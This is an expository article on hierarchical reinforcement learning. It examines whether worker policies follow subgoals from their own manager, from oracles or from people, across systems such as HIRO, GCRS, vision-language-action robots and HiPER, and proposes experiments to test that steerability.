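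However, the low level in this study is a planner that searches for actions each time it receives a subgoal, not a trained worker policy, so the 73.3% doesn't show how reliably a trained worker would follow the same subgoals. A trained policy might respond badly to a subgoal unlike those it practised on, even if a planner could reach it.

### When the worker is at fault

Oracle subgoals can also reveal a fault in the worker. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) varied how far ahead the goals were during training, then tested the policies on simulated robot-arm tasks, including ones with two, three and four cubes. During testing, an oracle planner gave every policy optimal subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead.

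Policies trained purely by imitation did much worse at the task as their training included more distant goals. The task was unchanged and the oracle still set subgoals at the same short distance, so the policies must have become worse at following nearby subgoals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had the same problem to a lesser extent, depending on the training objective.

The reason is that hindsight training labels each recorded action with a state that the agent reached later, and a much later state may reveal little about why the agent took that action. Suppose a dataset shows a robot moving three cubes to their places in every possible order, equally often. The final arrangement is the same in all six orders, so it doesn't show which cube to pick up first. A state recorded just after the first cube moved identifies that cube, which gives log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information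 about the choice.

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. If I is the information that a future state gives about the current action, once the current state is known, then

$$I(A_t;\,S_{t+k}\mid S_t)\;\ge\; I(A_t;\,S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)\qquad\text{when } k'>k$$

The proof assumes that the recorded agent chose its actions from the current state alone. The information can stay the same over longer distances, but it falls when different routes lead to the same later state. Also, if the robot makes a mistake and corrects it, the later state doesn't show the mistake.

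A policy trained on many uninformative goals can learn to do whatever is usual in its current state and give little weight to the goal. The researchers checked for this by measuring how much the policy's action changed after small changes to the goal or the state. As training goals became more distant, the policies became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when they were given a nearby goal. Mixing unrelated goals into the training data had the same effect.

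They then trained policies on distant goals while making them imitate the sensitivities of a policy trained only on nearby goals. This improved performance across 16 environments, especially in tasks with several objects, which suggests that the loss of sensitivity causes at least some of the failures. Penalising sensitivity to the state instead helped a little on simpler tasks but didn't work on more complex ones.

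These results may help explain why HIQL's worker did so well in the oracle test. HIQL trains its worker on subgoals a limited number of steps ahead, so the worker doesn't have to learn from the distant goals that weakened Zhou and colleagues' policies. But the tasks also differed, and success in a maze doesn't show that the same training would work on tasks with several cubes.

### The limits of oracle subgoals

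Subgoals from successful routes are easier for a worker than arbitrary ones. An agent can reach them, they usually resemble the training data, and they leave the agent well placed to continue. HIQL's oracle used subgoals on the shortest route, and the PushT oracle used states from a demonstration. A worker that does well with these could still fail if the subgoal were behind it or in a part of the maze that the data rarely covers.

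The fault may also lie in the combination of manager and worker, which Grislain and colleagues call a *coupling mismatch*. Each level may work well on its own, but the manager sets subgoals that this worker can't reach, or the worker has had little practice with the subgoals this manager sets. An oracle test changes the combination, so we can't always use it to trace a failure to one level.

In an extreme example, the ant that covers three quarters of every distance always reaches the target with its own manager but fails when an oracle gives it the correct stopping points. The oracle test correctly shows that the worker falls short, but a researcher who looked only at its score would underestimate how well the two levels work together. Similarly, retraining in ORCHID improved the manager and worker's joint performance but made the worker slightly worse at following subgoals from expert recordings.

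As in HIQL's oracle test, the 73.3% that Caselli and colleagues report is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the final goal, not the share of subgoals it reached on the way.

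## Will a worker follow subgoals that its own manager did not set?

Oracle subgoals come from outside the hierarchy, but they lie on a good route to the goal. A person steering an ant might want to send it somewhere off that route, such as back the way it came.

A trained manager's subgoals can be so predictable that the worker doesn't need them. Suppose the manager always sends the ant east along the bottom corridor of the ⊃-shaped maze, then up, then west along the top. A worker could ignore the subgoals, choose its direction from the ant's position alone, and still reach every subgoal. If a person then set subgoals three units east, west, north or south at random while the ant was in the bottom corridor, the ant would still walk east and reach about a quarter of them.

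How likely a worker is to follow subgoals that its own manager did not set depends on how much that manager's subgoals vary during training. HIRO's manager adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its subgoals while it explores. Ant Maze also uses a random target in every training episode, so the worker practises more than one route, while the target in Ant Push and Ant Fall is always the same. The worker's buffer holds only the last 400 full episodes, so it eventually loses the more varied subgoals that the manager set before it was trained.

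### Training HIRO's worker on random subgoals

An obvious remedy is to train the worker on subgoals that its manager never set. Nachum and colleagues did this by relabelling the worker's experience with random subgoals. For example, if the ant moved from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0) while its subgoal was (6, 0), the reward was −5.8, the negative of its remaining distance to the subgoal. The same movement can also be used to train the worker on the subgoal (−3, 5), with a reward of about −5.9.

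Training started faster but levelled off early, and Nachum and colleagues suspect that having to satisfy almost any conceivable goal made the worker's job harder. That is plausible for HIRO because its subgoals specify the ant's pose as well as its position. A random subgoal might be a pose that the ant can't hold, so the worker would spend part of its training trying to approach it.

The evidence is a set of learning curves for task performance, averaged over ten runs. They don't show whether the worker became worse at reaching its manager's subgoals, as the hypothesis implies, or better at reaching arbitrary ones, which is what matters to a person who wants to steer it. Comparing how often the two workers reached the same random subgoals would have answered the second question.

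A version of HIRO whose worker was trained only on random subgoals and then frozen beat ordinary HIRO at gathering apples. A worker can therefore be useful to a manager it never trained with, at least on open ground. But the manager had millions of steps to learn what this worker could do, which a person giving instructions wouldn't have.

### Does practising more subgoals make a worker worse?

Some later results fit the hypothesis. Nachum and colleagues (2019) compared HIRO with a version that added HAC-style goal relabelling, and they describe plain HIRO as the best performer across their four ant tasks. Subgoals in that study were only positions on the floor, so impossible poses can't explain the difference. However, HAC relabels goals at every level, so the cause may have been the manager's training rather than the worker's.

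Zhou, Dong and Kao's robot-arm policies became less sensitive to the goal when their training included unrelated goals. A worker that trains on many subgoals unrelated to its recorded actions may likewise become less sensitive to its subgoal.

HAC is evidence on the other side, since its worker also practises many extra subgoals and HAC outperformed HIRO in the comparison by Levy and colleagues. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the better result to the worker's broader training. Unlike random subgoals, HAC's extra subgoals also come with examples of how to reach them, because they are places the worker actually went.

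Specialising in its own manager's subgoals, by contrast, made ORCHID's worker slightly worse at following expert ones. Together, these results suggest that the kind of extra practice matters more than the amount, though none of the experiments varied only the range of the worker's subgoals.

### Subgoals from an expert's map

A manager can be a planner instead of a trained network, as in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025). An expert supplies a simplified map of the environment, such as a grid of cells with walls, doors and keys, and a rule that converts the agent's exact state into a place on the map. A shortest-path algorithm finds a route to the goal, and the next cell on the route becomes the worker's subgoal. In this system, called GCRS, the worker controls a small rectangular agent with a magnet for dragging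 objects.

The worker's reward is

$$r + \gamma V(\phi(x')) - V(\phi(x))$$

where r is the task reward, x and x′ are the states before and after the action, φ converts a state into a cell, and V is minus the cost of the remaining route. The subgoal isn't in the formula. Suppose the goal is two cells east and two cells north across open floor, and the planner picks the cell to the east. If the worker goes north instead, it is just as close to the goal and earns the same reward. The planner then draws up a new route from there.

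If someone overrode the planner with a subgoal that led away from the agent's goal, the worker would score worse by following it. Ignoring the discount and the task reward, the worker earns +1 for moving one cell closer to the goal and −1 for moving one cell further away.

Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that their use of subgoals doesn't change which behaviour is optimal for the task. With enough training, they argue, the worker would overcome the bias of even a very inaccurate map. They also say that a good controller should tolerate errors in the plan and even improve on it. For example, the agent can go through a partly open door before the map counts it as open. This is sensible if the aim is to finish the task, but it means that a perfectly trained worker has no reason to follow a bad subgoal.

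The proof relies on the state and the task together determining the subgoal, so the worker never gets two different subgoals for the same state and task during training. Its training therefore doesn't directly prepare it for a person picking a different neighbouring cell, and its behaviour in that case is untested.

Even so, the worker seems to use its subgoals. Jewett and Saisubramanian trained another policy with the same reward but without the subgoal as input. This policy matched GCRS in a U-shaped maze and came close when the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, but it did much worse when the layout changed between episodes, as in a room with randomly placed strips of lava. The subgoals evidently gave the worker useful information about the new layout.

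GCRS also worked on tasks it hadn't trained on. After training in mazes with at most one dividing wall, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in mazes with two or three. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time. These rates measure success at the whole task, and the subgoals were familiar, since in both cases the planner still set a neighbouring cell as the subgoal. A coarser map, which described subgoals only as being near an object or door, failed with the new colours until the researchers added the object's position to the subgoal. The results therefore show that familiar subgoals can guide a worker through unfamiliar tasks, but not that a worker can follow unfamiliar subgoals.

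An outside manager can also set subgoals that are impossible to reach because its map leaves something out. If the grid doesn't record which side of a locked door the agent is on, the manager may send the agent through the door. Jewett and Saisubramanian avoided this by redrawing the cells around doors. Otherwise, the worker's reach rate would have included failures caused by the manager.

### Robots that take instructions in words

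In many recent robots, the worker is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It accepts instructions from almost any source. The manager is often a vision-language model, which takes images of the scene and generates an instruction such as "pick up the cup". Developers often train the two separately, so the worker has to follow instructions from a manager it was not trained with.

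In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) swapped the parts of such a system one at a time, mainly on simulated tabletop tasks. Making the manager larger had little effect, although letting it reason before answering helped. Changing the worker had a large effect. The bigger of two workers did consistently better, and the worst was a small worker with extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator used for testing.

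The drop is surprising because practice in the test environment should make a robot better at moving around in it. It was largest on long tasks, which require the worker to follow a series of instructions. Hu and colleagues think the extra training probably made the worker less able to follow instructions, including slight rewordings of familiar ones. This resembles ORCHID's loss with expert subgoals, but they inferred the explanation from task scores and earlier research.

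In one version of the system, another model checked whether the robot had carried out the current instruction, using information from inside the simulator to be as accurate as possible. When the instruction was complete, control returned to the manager. The share of instructions completed within a fixed time, according to this check, would have measured how reliably the worker reached its subgoals, but the main results are success rates for whole tasks.

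*Hi Robot* (2025) scores the manager's instructions separately from progress on the task. A human evaluator, who doesn't know which system is running, judges whether each instruction fits the person's request and the current scene (*instruction accuracy*). The evaluator also records the share of objects that end up in the right place (*task progress*). Each method gets 20 trials per task.

Instruction accuracy measures how well the manager interpreted the person's request. If the manager correctly outputs "pick up the plate" and the worker picks up a cup, the instruction still counts as correct. Task progress may suffer, but that score doesn't show whether the worker ignored the instruction or failed while trying to follow it. Measuring the worker would require a third score for how often the robot did what the manager instructed.

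Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, set out to make the worker easier to direct. They started with robot-arm recordings that had about 38,000 task labels, such as "put the carrot in the pot". They then used other models to describe the same recordings in more detail, which produced nearly two million commands. Some commands name a small step ("reach for the carrot"), some name a movement ("move left"), and some give points in the camera image for the gripper to follow. At each moment the worker receives one command and isn't told the overall task, much as in Dayan and Hinton's information hiding.

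The robot's task success rate was close to 100% when a person chose the commands. This is good evidence that the worker can follow someone other than its usual manager, and that practicing a wide range of commands doesn't have to make a worker less useful. Like HAC's hindsight subgoals, the extra commands describe things the robot did. The success rate doesn't measure how often the worker carries out each command, because a person who sees the arm miss can give another one.

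When told to "move left", the worker moves left towards an object, probably because the arm in the recordings usually moved left to reach something. A person can therefore use commands to steer the robot between sensible actions, but can't fully control its movements. Someone who wanted the arm to move left into empty space, perhaps to keep it out of the way, might not get that result.

### When one language model sets and follows the subgoals

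Some agents based on language models have no separate worker. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to write, at every turn, whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The larger of their two models succeeded 97.4% of the time on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for the best earlier method.

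These figures measure success at the task. Peng and colleagues also report how often the model switches subgoals and how long it keeps them, but not how often it completes one. The model gets no reward for completing a subgoal. It gets 10 points for finishing the task and loses 0.1 for each badly formatted turn. It also gets a small penalty every time it keeps its subgoal, to stop it from using the same one for the whole episode.

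With the smaller model, a penalty of 0.3 per turn raised success on ALFWorld from 76.6% to 95.3%. At that rate, keeping a subgoal for ten turns incurs a total penalty of 3 points, even if the subgoal takes ten turns to complete. A switch is therefore poor evidence that the previous subgoal is finished. In one example from the paper, the subgoal is "find and cool a cup", but the model switches to a new subgoal as soon as it picks up a cup, before cooling it. It then goes to the fridge, which makes sense for the task, although read literally, the first subgoal was only half done when the model switched.

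Writing down a subgoal seems to help some training methods. When Peng and colleagues added the written-subgoal format to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the smaller model's success rate rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. With another algorithm, GRPO, it fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. The gain with PPO doesn't prove that the written subgoal controls the action, because the model also sees the overall task every time it acts.

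A researcher could edit the model's subgoal to test whether the model follows it. The model reads its previous subgoal at the start of each turn, so the researcher could replace "find a cup" with "find a plate", prevent the model from switching subgoals, and see which object it looks for. If it kept looking for the cup, the subgoal would describe the model's behaviour more than direct it.

### How to test whether subgoals control a worker

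A claim that people can steer a worker should be specific enough for an experiment to disprove. For the ant, it might be: "The worker brings the ant within 1 unit of any accessible spot up to 10 units away, within 100 steps, at least 95% of the time, whoever chooses the spot." Distances follow the shortest walkable route. The table lists five tests of this claim and, for each, the closest experiment in the studies examined here.

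| Test | Result that would refute the claim | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw subgoals without using the manager | The reach rate is clearly below 95%, even if it is higher for the manager's own subgoals | Partly. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* measured how often workers reached nearby subgoals, but took them from optimal routes |
| Measure the reach rate at each distance | It is clearly below 95% at any distance up to 10 units | No full test found |
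| Give different subgoals from the same state | The ant goes to much the same place whichever subgoal it gets | Partly. FuN's researchers held different directions fixed and plotted the paths, without measuring accuracy |
| Set subgoals that conflict with the task | The worker reaches them clearly less than 95% of the time | No full test found |
| Compare with a worker that gets no subgoal | It reaches the chosen spots about as often | Partly. Jewett and Saisubramanian made the comparison for task success |

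For the tests to be fair, the starting states should come from all over the maze, including places the ant rarely visits under the trained manager. The subgoals should be drawn in equal numbers at each distance from the ant. Drawing them evenly by area would mostly test long walks, because on open floor three quarters of the area within 10 units of the ant is more than 5 units away. The researcher also has to leave out subgoals that no worker could reach in time.

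The number of trials depends on the claim. If a worker's true reach rate were 95%, it would complete 59 independent trials without a miss only about 5% of the time:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

If a worker succeeds 59 times in a row at a given distance, that is reasonable evidence that its success rate at that distance is above 95%. Similar evidence for a rate above 99% would take 299 successes in a row. The test should also cover several separately trained workers, because results in this field vary so much between training runs.

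Testing different subgoals from the same state is easy in a simulator, which can put the ant back where it was. The worker that always walks east would fail this test at once. The recorded paths also provide a baseline without any new trials. The researcher can pair each path with a subgoal from another trial that started in the same state, and count how often the ant happened to reach that subgoal. If the ant reaches these swapped subgoals nearly as often as the assigned ones, the subgoal has little influence.

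When a subgoal conflicts with the task, a worker may miss it for reasons other than the conflict. An ant might fail to walk back to the start because it rarely practised doing so, rather than because the task reward taught it to head for the target. HIRO's worker observes the target's location, so a researcher could test for interference by moving only the target and keeping the starting state and subgoal fixed. If the worker reaches the subgoal less often when the target lies in the opposite direction, the task is interfering. Interference seems most likely in systems such as FuN and GCRS, where the task reward is part of the worker's training.

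The last comparison guards against easy subgoals. Suppose a worker reaches 80% of its subgoals, but a worker that receives no subgoal passes within 1 unit of the same spots 60% of the time. The subgoals then account for only half of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{0.80-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.5$$

The worker without a subgoal could be a separate policy, as in Jewett and Saisubramanian's experiment, or the same policy with its subgoal input replaced by a constant. A separate policy is safer, because a network that has always received a subgoal may behave erratically without one, which would make the original worker seem to follow its subgoals more closely than it does.
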